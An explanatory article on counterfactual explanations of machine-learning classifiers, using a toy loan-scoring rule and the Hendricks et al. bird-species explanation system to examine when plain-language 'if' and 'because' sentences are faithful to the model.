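# Counterfactual explanations of classifiers in plain language, and whether their wording is faithful to the model

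## What a sentence about changed features says, worked through on a small loan model

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a set of classes, such as a photograph to a species of bird, or a loan application to "approve" or "refuse". The model receives the input as a list of features, which are recorded properties such as income or savings. Developers usually train classifiers on past data, and the result can contain millions of interacting numbers. Reading these out would not help a person whose application has failed. A counterfactual explanation names changes to the input that would have produced a different answer, without describing the model's internal workings. An example is "You would have been approved if your income had been 50,000."

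Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), proposed sentences of this kind for automated decisions, partly because a company can produce them without disclosing its model. Their example is a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Three years later, *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) reviewed 39 papers with algorithms for finding the changed input, called the counterfactual. A person or program then has to put the counterfactual into words, and those words can be wrong about the model even when the search made no mistakes.

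Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and reports that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else, even when they don't name the alternative. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but a poor answer to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either. With a classifier, the alternative is a class that the input did not get, called its contrast class. The loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused her rather than approving her. Such questions are often easier to answer than a plain "why?". For example, to explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs, without describing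 the wings or eyes. Miller also warns that some writers use "counterfactual" for the outcome that did not happen. In work on classifiers, the word normally means the changed input that would have led to that outcome.

### A loan model with three features

Suppose a bank uses this rule, with both amounts in thousands:

score = income/10 + savings/5; approve if the score is 6 or more.

The bank also records whether the applicant owns a home, but the rule doesn't use this. One applicant rents, earns 40 and has saved 5. Her score is 4 + 1 = 5, so the model refuses her. The rule is too crude for a real bank to use, but anybody can work out the model's whole behaviour by arithmetic and so check whether any sentence about it is true.

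With two classes, there is only one possible contrast class. If the bank sent scores from 5.5 up to 6 to a loan officer, there would be two. An income of 45 would then explain why the applicant was refused rather than referred, but not why she was refused rather than approved. Any sentence of the form "the result would have been different if..." would be ambiguous between the two contrasts.

### Finding the changed input

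The standard search, from Wachter and colleagues, looks for the input x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's output for the candidate x′, y′ is the output the applicant wanted, and d is a distance between the two inputs. The squared term penalizes missing the target, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The distance term keeps the candidate close to the real applicant. In practice, one solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, state the same task with a strict condition instead of the penalty, as finding the nearest input to which the model gives a different class.

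The result of the search depends on what "near" means. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the median absolute deviation of its feature, which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value, and then adding up the results. A change of a given size thus counts for less in a feature on which people differ widely. Suppose this deviation is 10 for income and 4 for savings. Raising the applicant's income by 10 gives a distance of 10/10 = 1, and raising her savings by 5 gives 5/4 = 1.25, so the search returns an income of 50. If savings varied more among the bank's customers, with a deviation of 10, the same increase in savings would give a distance of only 0.5, and the search would return savings of 10. Her letter would then name savings instead of income because other customers' savings vary more, even though the model and her own finances are the same.

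A different formula for distance gives a different answer again. If we square the changes and add them up, the nearest approved applicant earns 42 and has saved 9, at a distance of 4 + 16 = 20, compared with 25 for changing savings alone and 100 for changing income alone. Squaring favours several moderate changes over one large one. Wachter and colleagues found that the formula also mattered on real data, using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. Under plain squared distance, the search made large changes to the grade average, producing absurd values such as 8.4 and −1.6. Under the distance they recommend, it left the grade average unchanged for all five students shown and changed the exam score, along with race in two cases.

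For any finite λ, the penalty makes the search stop slightly short of the target. In the loan model, with the first set of deviations and a target score of 6, the best candidate raises the score by 1 − 1/(2λ). This gives an income of 45 for λ = 1, 49.5 for λ = 10 and 49.95 for λ = 100, and the model still refuses the loan at all three. Verma and colleagues call a counterfactual valid when the model puts it in the desired class. To check this, one has to run the model on the exact values that will appear in the sentence. Rounding 49.95 up to 50 happens to make the counterfactual valid here, but rounding it down to 49 would not.

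Later methods add conditions to the search. Verma and colleagues list the usual ones: the search should change only features that a person can change, change few of them, stay close to the training data, and respect known causal links, such as the fact that a person gets older while earning a degree. Recent work keeps the preference for few changes. *FCx* (2026), for example, counts the features that differ and tries to keep that number small. These conditions affect which input the search returns, but they don't determine how the bank describes it.

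### From the changed input to the letter

To write the letter, a program first lists the features that differ between the original and the changed input. A rule or a member of staff chooses which ones to mention and in what order. The program then fills in a template such as "You would have been approved if your [feature] had been [value]." Wachter and colleagues used sentences of this type for the law students, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score".

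Most of the harm can happen when the program selects which changes to mention. Suppose a search returns an income of 45 and savings of 7.5, which score 4.5 + 1.5 = 6. If the program drops the savings to shorten the letter, the remaining sentence is false, because an income of 45 with the old savings scores only 5.5. If the search instead returns an income of 50 and owning a home, dropping the home improves the sentence, because the higher income is enough by itself. The program cannot tell these cases apart from the list of changes alone, so it has to run the model again on the remaining changes.

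Even a sentence that passes this check reflects a choice about which feature to mention. An income of 50 or savings of 10 would each be enough for approval, so the bank can truthfully write either. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that selecting features is a subjective decision with real consequences, and that it gives the company power it can use for its own ends. For example, a bank that wanted more deposits would have a reason to write about savings.

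Swapping the order of "income 45 and savings 7.5" doesn't change whether the sentence is true, but a reader may take the first feature to be the more important one, which nothing in the search supports. The small words in the template need more care because they can change the claim. "Had been 50" reports one tested value, while "had been at least 50" also covers every higher income. That broader claim is true of this rule but may not be true of others.

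### Which changes were needed

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give an exact test for superfluous changes. Write C(x) for the model's answer and x(E) for the input after a set of changes E. The set counts as an explanation if

C(x(E)) ≠ C(x), and C(x(E′)) = C(x) for every smaller part E′ of E.

A minimal change set is a set of changes that together alter the model's answer, when no smaller part of the set does. The new values have to be chosen beforehand, because they affect which sets are minimal. For the applicant, moving income to 50 is a minimal change set by itself, but moving it to 45 alters the answer only when combined with a second change.

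| Changed input | Score and answer | Income put back to 40 | Other change undone | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50 | 6, approve | 5, refuse | – | income |
| Savings 10 | 6, approve | – | 5, refuse | savings |
| Income 50, owns a home | 6, approve | 5, refuse | 6, approve | income |
| Income 45, savings 7.5 | 6, approve | 5.5, refuse | 5.5, refuse | income and savings together |
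| Income 50, savings 10 | 7, approve | 6, approve | 6, approve | income; savings |

The shortcut of undoing one change at a time to see whether the refusal returns fails when either of two changes would secure the loan alone. It works for the home owner on 50, whose refusal returns when her income goes back to 40 but not when she goes back to renting. It also works for income 45 with savings 7.5, where undoing either change brings back the refusal. For income 50 with savings 10, however, the loan is still approved when either change is undone. A program that mentioned only the changes whose removal restores the refusal would therefore mention neither income nor savings, as if neither mattered.

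The remedy is to keep undoing changes, as an algorithm in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) does. It undoes a change, keeps the result if the answer still differs from the original one, and then tries to undo more. Starting from income 50 and savings 10, it arrives at income alone and at savings alone, and returns whichever change is smaller when measured in deviations. With the first set of deviations above, that is income. The letter is then accurate but doesn't mention that changing savings alone would also have worked. Checking every smaller combination of changes can also take a lot of computation, since ten changes have 1,022 smaller non-empty combinations. The loan model doesn't require checking them all, because undoing more of the improvements never raises the score, but this isn't guaranteed for a trained model.

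Feature attribution methods give each feature a number, but these numbers are not enough to show which changes an applicant needs. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could come in. Fernández-Loría and colleagues demonstrate the problem with small made-up models, and the loan example has the same structure. With income 45 and savings 7.5, whichever change comes second tips the decision and gets all the credit, so each feature averages one half. With income 50 and savings 10, whichever change comes first tips it, so each feature again averages one half. SHAP therefore gives both applicants the same numbers, even though one needs both changes and the other needs only one, the difference an applicant would most want to know.

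### "If" and "because"

The definition in Wachter and colleagues combines two claims. The first is that the model gave this score *because* certain features had certain values. The second is that *if* those features had had other values and everything else had stayed the same, the model would have given a different score. Although they sound like one thought, one claim is safer to make than the other.

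"If your income had been 50, the bank would have approved you" can be tested by running the model with income 50, savings 5 and renting. "The bank refused you because your income was 40" can mean several things, so no single test settles it. It is true if it means that some other income would have led to approval. It is false if it means that an income of 40 is enough for a refusal, since someone who earns 40 and has saved 10 gets the loan, or that any other income would have changed the answer, since 45 would not have. It misleads an ordinary reader if she takes it to mean that her income was the reason and her savings were not, since "because your savings were 5" is equally justified.

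Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, make these differences exact. They separate "if it were not the case that E, the decision would have been different", where E is something in the applicant's present situation, from "if it were the case that E", where E is absent from it. In the strict version for a single person, the "were not" form requires that the decision change whatever new values replace E. The loan applicant has no such E, because the model still refuses her if her income, her savings or both are lower. The "were" form comes in different strengths. An income of 50 would change the decision for her, given her savings, which meets the weakest version, called credulous in the paper. The same income would not be enough for someone with no savings, who would score 5 and be refused. An income of 60 is a stronger explanation, because nobody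 who has it is refused, whatever their savings.

Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods give only the credulous kind. They also prove that no method can do all of the following: return an explanation for every decision, build it from the person's current values, and guarantee that replacing those values in any way changes the decision. Some decisions therefore have no strict "because" explanation.

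Researchers disagree about how far a counterfactual explanation can be worded as a "because". Verma and colleagues hold that counterfactual explanations do not explicitly answer why a decision came out as it did. Fernández-Loría and colleagues write that a system denied credit because annual income is below average, though they list this as one of several separate explanations of the same refusal. Barocas and colleagues attribute the difference to purpose. Explaining what counted against a person justifies the decision, while explaining what would have reversed it guides her next attempt, and the two purposes may call for different features. For the small model, at least, the bank could accurately say that it refused the applicant because her income and savings together gave a score of 5 and approval requires 6. This wording is longer than the usual template and reveals part of the rule,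 which a bank may not want. Some refusals also have several independent grounds, and removing only one of them does not change the decision.

### The model, the data and the world

Every claim so far has been about model dependence, which means whether the model's answer changes when one feature changes and the rest of the input stays the same. Sentences about changed features are easy to confuse with two other kinds of claim, and home ownership illustrates the difference.

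Suppose that last year the bank had 1,000 applicants. Of the 400 home owners, 280 (70 per cent) got a loan, and of the 600 renters, 180 (30 per cent) did. "Owners get approval more often than renters" is then a true statement of association. The association exists because owners in this invented town earn more and have saved more. The model does not depend on ownership, so changing "rents" to "owns" in the applicant's record leaves her score at 5. "You would have been approved if you had owned a home" is therefore false as a statement about the model, even though the approval rates make it seem plausible.

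Actually buying a home could lower the score, because a purchase takes a deposit. If the applicant spent her savings of 5 on one, her score would fall to 4. A neighbour who earns 40 and has saved 10 scores exactly 6 and can have the loan today, but he would be refused if he first put the 10 into a house. So ownership is associated with approval in the data and has no influence inside the model, yet buying a home would lead to the neighbour's refusal. If a sentence about ownership doesn't make clear which of these three facts it describes, the reader has to guess.

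The same care applies to features that the model does use. In the loan example of Karimi and colleagues, a person with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is told that a salary of $100,000 would have secured the loan. But if people save 30 per cent of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the two together are enough. Likewise, if 30 per cent of any raise went into the savings of the loan applicant here, an income of 46.25 would bring her savings to 6.875 and her score to 6. "If your income had been 50" is true of the model, but if she took it as advice, she would aim for a larger raise than she would need.

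The opposite error is also possible. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a model that uses income and years of employment. A rejected applicant is told to raise his income, so he moves to a better-paid job, which resets his years of employment to zero. The model rejects him again. Barocas and colleagues discuss the same two features and note that such advice tacitly assumes everything else can stay constant. Wachter and colleagues had included that condition in their definition, but short templates usually omit it.

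An income of 50 would have led the bank's model to approve the loan, but running the model cannot establish whether a higher income makes people more likely to repay. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) states formally that a model's prediction is always an effect of its input, whereas the true outcome may cause some of the features or share a cause with them. Wachter and colleagues accept this limit. Their explanations describe what a belief depends on, whether or not the belief is sound, and they give the example of a person who trusts others more for being Capricorns. They also defend doing without a causal model, because accurate ones are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay reader. This is a fair defence of using the counterfactual sentence to describe the model, but a weaker defence of using it as advice.

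### Are counterfactual explanations always truthful?

*Causal Machine Learning* makes the strong claim that counterfactual explanations are "always truthful w.r.t. the underlying model", since they use the model's actual predictions. The survey is comparing them with methods that approximate the model, such as LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one input. The claim is convincing in that comparison, because running the model on an applicant's real data and on the changed data shows exactly what it does with those two inputs, while an approximation may be wrong about that applicant.

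The guarantee covers only the pair of inputs. Suppose the real applicant rents and earns 40, and the changed applicant owns a home and earns 50. The model refuses the first and approves the second, but a writer can still draw false sentences from that pair, such as "You needed to earn 50 and own a home" or "Renting counted against you". The most literal version, "You would have been approved if you had earned 50 and owned a home", is true but misleading, since a reader will reasonably assume that the bank mentions the home because owning one affects the decision. Ruling out that sentence requires the test for minimal change sets, which takes further runs of the model.

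An explanation can also mislead by leaving a feature out. A letter that mentions only income lets the applicant think that her savings played no part. Wachter and colleagues found a more serious case with the law students. For black students, the search changed race as well as the exam score, which revealed that the predictions depended on race. For white students, it did not change race, although the same network produced their predictions. Wachter and colleagues rightly conclude that when a counterfactual leaves a protected feature unchanged, this is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

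Tense also changes what the sentence claims. "You would have been approved" is about the model that made the decision. "You will be approved if you earn 50" is a forecast, and Verma and colleagues note that it assumes the bank will still use the same classifier when the applicant comes back. So the survey's "always" seems right for the tested inputs but too strong for the sentences people write about them.

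### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation that is true of the model is usually called faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether it is faithful or the model's answer is correct. "The bank refused you because you rent" is plausible because it fits the approval rates and what people expect of banks, but it is unfaithful to this model. A faithful explanation can also be implausible, as it would be here if the rule had included the applicant's star sign.

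Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse a persuasive explanation with a faithful one. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive account of how the model reached it. If the account is unfaithful, its persuasiveness makes things worse. They argue that people's judgments of whether an explanation is good cannot measure its faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people with their work without being faithful. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and would make better decisions without learning anything about how the model works.

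They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. In the loan letter, "If your income had been 50" is true, but it gives only one of two single changes that would have been enough. Adding "or if your savings had been 10" makes the explanation more faithful, and giving the whole rule would make it complete.

However carefully it is worded, a counterfactual explanation can be entirely right about which inputs the answer depends on and still give no information about the steps in between. A second bank could compute no score and instead look up each combination of income and savings in a long table whose answers all match the first bank's rule. The same "if" sentences would be true of both banks' models, but "Your score was one point short" would be true only of the first. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many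 tests of faithfulness assume that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, and they leave open whether the assumption is a good one.

One can settle any such question about the small model by reading its rule, but this isn't possible with a large trained model, so researchers use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results of these tests can vary across tasks and models, and it describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

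## Birds: explanations that name a missing attribute

A programmer can test how income affects a loan model by changing that value and running the model again. It is harder to test whether an image classifier relies on the colour of a bird's wings, because no single pixel value records that colour. Someone has to repaint the wings and still end up with a believable bird, which was difficult with real photographs in 2018. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by comparing descriptions instead of changing pictures. Its system looks for an attribute that another species usually has and that the bird in the photograph seems to lack, then writes a sentence such as "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings."

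These sentences are called counterfactual explanations, but the system never tests whether the classifier would have given a different answer for a bird with black wings. A sentence can therefore describe the bird accurately but be wrong about what would have changed the classifier's answer.

The photographs come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 North American bird species. Nobody had written explanations of this kind for a program to learn from. Each photograph would have needed one for each of the 199 species it doesn't show, or more than two million in total. Hendricks and colleagues therefore built the sentences from existing parts.

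### Building the sentence

Given a photograph and its species, the system finds the most similar photograph of any other species and uses that second species as the contrast class. It measures similarity by comparing the lists of numbers that a late layer of a neural network computes from each photograph. This tends to pair a cardinal with another red bird, such as a scarlet tanager, rather than with a pelican. Hendricks and colleagues wanted the paired birds to share some attributes because the explanation would otherwise be trivial. The contrast class need not be the species to which the classifier gave its second-highest score.

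Next, the system needs attributes that are typical of the contrast class. It gets them from an earlier program by Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, which justifies a label in words, for example by pointing to a western grebe's long white neck and red eye. The program receives a species name and a set of image features from a bird classifier with an accuracy of 84 per cent, and writes a sentence one word at a time. Training pushes it towards the words that people used for the same photograph. It also earns a reward for naming attributes that set the species apart. To compute the reward, a separate text classifier takes the finished sentence w, without the picture, and estimates which species it describes:

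R(w) = p(C | w)

Here C is the correct species. A sentence about a white bird with grey wings scores low because it fits many species. The 2018 system collects the sentences that this program generates for photographs of the contrast class and uses grammatical rules to split them into noun phrases such as "black wings". Each phrase is a candidate for the explanation.

An "evidence checker" then scores how well each candidate fits the original photograph. Hendricks and colleagues tried two. One is a small classifier that combines numerical codes for the picture and the phrase, and outputs a score near 1 if the phrase fits and near 0 if it doesn't. The other is the phrase-critic, which *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes in more detail. It uses an existing model, trained on other photographs, that draws a box around the part of the picture that best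 matches a phrase and scores the match. These raw scores are hard to compare. A correctly located "yellow belly" may score lower than a correctly located "yellow eye", because a belly has less definite edges. The phrase-critic learns to combine the phrases, the boxed regions and the raw scores into one comparable number.

To learn this, it needs false descriptions as well as true ones, but people only describe what they see. Hendricks and colleagues made false descriptions by flipping attributes, for example by changing "red head" to "black head" and leaving the rest of the sentence alone. They made ten for each photograph. The critic scores the true and the flipped description, and training reduces this loss:

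loss = max(0, S(flipped) − S(true) + 1)

If the true description scores 1.5 and the flipped one 0.9, the loss is 0.4. It reaches zero once the true description leads by at least 1. A flipped description forces the critic to rely on a single detail. Sentences about other species would have been a simpler source of false descriptions, but Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2017) found in *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* that these can be too different to be useful, as when the choice is between a cardinal and an American crow.

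Flipping assumes that a bird with a red head doesn't also have a black one. This is usually right, but the 2016 program described an American goldfinch as having "a black and white wing". For such a bird, changing "white wing" to "black wing" produces a true phrase that the critic learns to treat as false.

Finally, the system takes the phrase with the lowest score, negates it by rule, and puts the name of the contrast class in front. For example, "this bird has black wings" is negated to "this bird does not have black wings". The method sets no threshold that a score must fall below for an attribute to count as absent, so even if every candidate were visible in the photograph, the system would still pick the lowest-scoring one and say that the bird lacks it.

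### What the two scores measure

Hendricks and colleagues compared the two checkers with a random choice among the candidate phrases. For both measures in the table, lower is better.

| How the phrase was chosen | Phrase error (%) | Accuracy with counterfactual text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase added | – | 54.38 |
| At random | 16.26 | 39.54 |
| Small classifier | 8.99 | 38.16 |
| Phrase-critic | 7.37 | 36.62 |

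Phrase error is the share of cases in which the supposedly missing attribute appears in people's descriptions of the same photograph. For example, it is an error to list black wings as missing when a person described the bird as having them. The phrase-critic makes fewer than half as many errors as random choice.

However, the measure probably misses many other errors. The descriptions come from *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-grained Visual Descriptions* (2016), for which online workers wrote ten one-sentence descriptions of each photograph.

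The workers had to describe the bird's appearance in at least ten words, without naming the species. Their sentences were almost always accurate but not always complete. Someone who writes about a red bird with a black face may not mention its black wings. If a system then wrongly said that this bird has no black wings, the mistake would not count as a phrase error. A phrase passes whenever no worker used it, which helps to explain why random choice has an error of only 16 per cent.

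The other measure starts with a sentence that describes the bird correctly, such as "this is a red bird with a red beak". A text classifier identifies the right species from such sentences 54.38 per cent of the time. The researchers then add the missing attribute as if the bird had it, for example "and green feathers", and run the text classifier again. If the attribute separates the two species, the text classifier should now make more mistakes.

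This is a counterfactual test, because the researchers change an input and observe the effect on the answer. But they test a text classifier that never receives a photograph, so its accuracy is not direct evidence about the image classifier whose answer the sentence is supposed to explain. The measure also isn't specific to the contrast class, because accuracy falls whenever the text classifier names any wrong species, not just the scarlet tanager.

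Most of the fall in accuracy doesn't depend on the checkers either, since a random candidate lowers accuracy by 14.84 points and the phrase-critic's choice lowers it by 17.76. One likely reason is that the program that supplies the candidates was trained with a reward for phrases that let a text classifier identify the species. In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues had called their text classifier an unfair measure for comparing their programs, because some of the programs had been trained to do well on it. They relied mainly on other measures, though they also reported the classifier's accuracy.

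### Checking the phrases against people's judgment

People can judge from a photograph whether an attribute is present, which avoids the problem of incomplete descriptions. For *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks and colleagues showed online workers 2,000 photographs with phrases from three versions of the system, and counted a phrase as correct when at least two of three workers agreed. The phrase-critic picked each sentence from 100 that the 2016 program had generated. Workers judged 77.96 per cent of its phrases correct, compared with 76.64 per cent when the system picked the most fluent sentence and 76.32 per cent when it used the raw scores of the box-drawing model.

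The difference is larger for whole sentences, which count as correct only if every phrase in them is correct. The paper's table lists 61.97 per cent for the phrase-critic, 52.10 for the most fluent sentence and 49.85 for the raw scores, but its text gives 59.67, 51.49 and 47.74. The phrase-critic leads the most fluent sentence by about ten points in the table and eight in the text. In both sets of figures, about two in five of the phrase-critic's sentences still contain a wrong attribute. In one failure, the system described a bird's black beak as red when the bird was holding a red fruit.

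The workers judged only sentences about attributes that the bird is supposed to have. For sentences about missing attributes, the paper gives only examples. So the evaluation shows that the critic is better than the alternatives at choosing accurate descriptions, but it doesn't measure how often a claim like "does not have black wings" is true.

### From a missing attribute to a reason

Suppose, though, that the checker is always right. The explanation then rests on this argument:

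1. Scarlet tanagers typically have black wings.
2. The bird in this photograph does not have black wings.
3. Therefore, the missing black wings are the reason that the classifier did not answer "Scarlet Tanager".

The fact that black wings are typical of Scarlet Tanagers doesn't show that the classifier's output depended on the wings. The argument also needs the premise that the classifier would have output "Scarlet Tanager" if the wings had been black and the rest of the picture the same, and nobody tested this by changing the wings and running the classifier again.

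Three hypothetical classifiers show how much depends on this premise. Each distinguishes cardinals, which have red wings and a black face, from scarlet tanagers, which have black wings and a red face. All three correctly classify every ordinary bird of either species.

| Rule | Cardinal as photographed | Wings turned black | Face turned red | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanager if the wings are black | Cardinal | Tanager | Cardinal | Tanager |
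| Tanager if the face is red | Cardinal | Cardinal | Tanager | Tanager |
| Tanager if the wings are black and the face is red | Cardinal | Cardinal | Cardinal | Tanager |

"It is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings" is a good explanation of a classifier that relies on the wings, but it is false of one that relies on the face. For a classifier that requires both, the minimal change set contains the wings and the face, so the sentence gives only half of it. The 2018 system could write the same sentence in all three cases, since none of its steps examines how the classifier gets from the picture's features to a species. Accuracy on ordinary photographs can't distinguish the three rules either. That requires a bird with the wings of one species and the face of the other.

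The system has some connection to the classifier. Its first step looks for birds that a network represents similarly, and the program that supplies the phrases uses features from a bird classifier. If those features contained no information about colour, the program would have trouble getting colours right. But a classifier's features can contain information that its final answer barely uses, so describing colours accurately doesn't show that colour affected the classification.

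The 2016 paper has some evidence of how strongly the wording follows the label. Hendricks and colleagues gave their program photographs with the wrong species name. When they labelled a cliff swallow or a Baltimore oriole as a painted bunting, a very colourful bird, the sentences included colours that were not in the picture. The picture still had some influence, since the colours given for the oriole were close to its real ones. But the program will write a justification for any label it receives, including one that no classifier has proposed.

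*Grounding Visual Explanations* suggests another wording, which for this pair of birds would be "If this bird had been a Scarlet Tanager, it would have had black wings." This sentence starts with the species and infers the wings, so a field guide is enough to support it, even though it sounds close to a statement about the classifier. A counterfactual explanation would start with the wings and infer the classifier's answer. The first can easily be true when the second is false, because black wings are not unique to scarlet tanagers. The same paper also uses them to distinguish a vermilion flycatcher from a cardinal, so even a classifier that was sensitive to wing colour would need something else to choose between the tanager and the flycatcher.

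Hendricks and colleagues knew that they were not testing the classifier. They write that selectively changing the wing's colour would be preferable, but that they reason about descriptions because such edits are difficult. They also state that their text is "not meant to reflect the internal reasoning process of the neural network". The generated sentences don't include this disclaimer, and later readers have taken them to claim more. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, describe the method's output as evidence that, "in case of presence, would change the image classification". Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, say more accurately that the method reduces to detecting whether attributes are present in the picture. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, object that the text comes from a separately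 trained model, which raises doubts about its faithfulness. They replace some of the classifier's internal features for one bird with those for another and run the rest of the classifier again, an early form of the editing that can supply the missing premise.

### Descriptions that the classifier may not use

A bird classifier can do well without using the attributes that distinguish the species, even when it receives descriptions of them. In *PEEB*, Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier by Menon and Vondrick that compares a photograph with text containing each species' name and a description of its appearance. When they gave each species a description that belonged to another, accuracy on CUB fell only from 53.78 to 52.88 per cent. When they kept the correct descriptions but removed the names, it fell to 5.89 per cent. Their own classifier, PEEB, matches descriptions to parts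 of the bird and doesn't use names. Swapping the descriptions reduced its accuracy from 64.33 to 0.88 per cent.

The swap showed that a description can be typical of a species and still make almost no difference to the classifier's answer. Without the swap, someone who saw Menon and Vondrick's classifier label a bird correctly, with a fitting description next to the label, would naturally assume that the description had helped. The experiment is not evidence that the classifier in the 2018 system ignored wings, because it tested text given to a classifier, and the 2018 classifier received only pictures.

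A more recent method tests phrases against a classifier that takes only pictures. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, first link the classifier's internal features to CLIP, a model that represents pictures and texts in a common space. For a phrase t, they compute the direction v in which the features z would have to move to match the phrase better. They then measure how steeply the classifier's score g for a class rises in that direction:

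influence of t = ∇g(z) · v

A positive number means that a small move towards the phrase raises the score, and a negative one means that it lowers the score. With ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the phrase that best matched the picture had a negative influence in 39 per cent of cases. So moving towards a phrase that fits the picture well can still lower the score of the answer it is supposed to explain. When Yamauchi and colleagues instead chose the phrase with the highest influence, the figure was 3.6 per cent. This result is less informative because the method selects phrases by the same quantity that the test measures.

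One could apply this calculation to "black wings" and the gap between the scores for scarlet tanager and cardinal. The result would be better evidence than the 2018 system had, but not a complete test, because the direction depends on how well the link to CLIP works and the slope describes a small change, which may not be enough to alter the answer. Researchers can also test the premise directly with computer-generated birds, such as those in *FunnyBirds* (2023), by removing the beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail and running the classifier again.

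Another solution is to use a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates whether named attributes such as "striped chest" are present and then computes the species from those estimates alone. A user can test an explanation that cites a missing striped chest by switching that attribute on and seeing whether the predicted species changes, much as one can change the income in the loan model. However, this tests only the second stage. If the model fails to detect stripes that are plainly visible, the explanation can truthfully say that the model did not detect a striped chest, but not that the bird doesn't have one.

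### Text that justifies or teaches

The 2016 paper offers the best defence of sentences that were never tested on the classifier. Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspection, which explains how a model arrived at its output, from justification, which explains how the visible evidence fits that output. An introspective explanation might say that a certain filter in the network was highly active. Few people trying to identify a grebe could use that, but they can look for a red eye. Two experienced bird watchers ranked five kinds of sentence for 91 photographs. Sentences that both depended on the picture and named distinctive attributes had the best average rank, 2.78 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, a modest lead over the plain descriptions at 3.11.

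Naming a missing attribute can improve a justification. In one example from the 2018 paper, the older program describes a blue-winged warbler as a yellow bird with a black wing and a pointy black beak, which also fits the common yellowthroat shown for comparison. Adding that the bird lacks a black face distinguishes the two. A learner who has just confused them needs this information, regardless of how any classifier works.

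Hendricks and colleagues did not test whether people learn from these sentences. The evidence for teaching is indirect because it comes from two studies that used pictures, and sentences might work better or worse. Goyal and colleagues taught 26 graduate students to tell pairs of bird species apart. After a mistake, some students saw an image highlighting the regions that would have to change for the classifier to prefer the other species. They later scored 78.77 per cent from memory, compared with 74.29 per cent for students who saw the regions most important for the predicted species and 71.09 per cent for students who were told only that they were wrong. These differences were statistically weak. The advantage over no explanation held at a confidence level of 87 per cent, and the advantage over the other highlighting at only 51 per cent, which is close to no evidence. Wang and Vasconcelos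 report a much larger effect for their own highlighted regions, with scores rising from chance level to 95 per cent.

Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that text about present and missing attributes can communicate a classifier's answer. In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, they trained a program to describe a bird in up to six claims, each marked true or false. A second program, the listener, guessed the classifier's answer from the claims alone. It succeeded in 52.76 per cent of cases when the claims were chosen to help it, and in 13.49 per cent when they were chosen only for accuracy. The helpful claims also improved people's guesses in a study with 40 people and five species. Teneggi and colleagues note that this approach is fundamentally different from finding the concepts that a classifier uses internally. Training selected the claims to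 help a listener work out the classifier's answer, which they could do whatever the classifier's reasons were.

Attributes can also help people make decisions. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 342 people to tell two species of sparrow apart with help from a concept bottleneck model that was right for eight of every ten pictures. People were right 73 per cent of the time without help, 79 per cent with the model's answer, 82 per cent when they also saw which attributes it had detected, and 83 per cent when they could change the attributes. Both results with attributes were significantly better than no help, but not significantly better than the answer alone. People who changed an attribute at least once were right 86 per cent of the time, though they may also have been more motivated. The listed attributes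 determined this model's answer, which was not guaranteed for the attributes named in the 2018 sentences.

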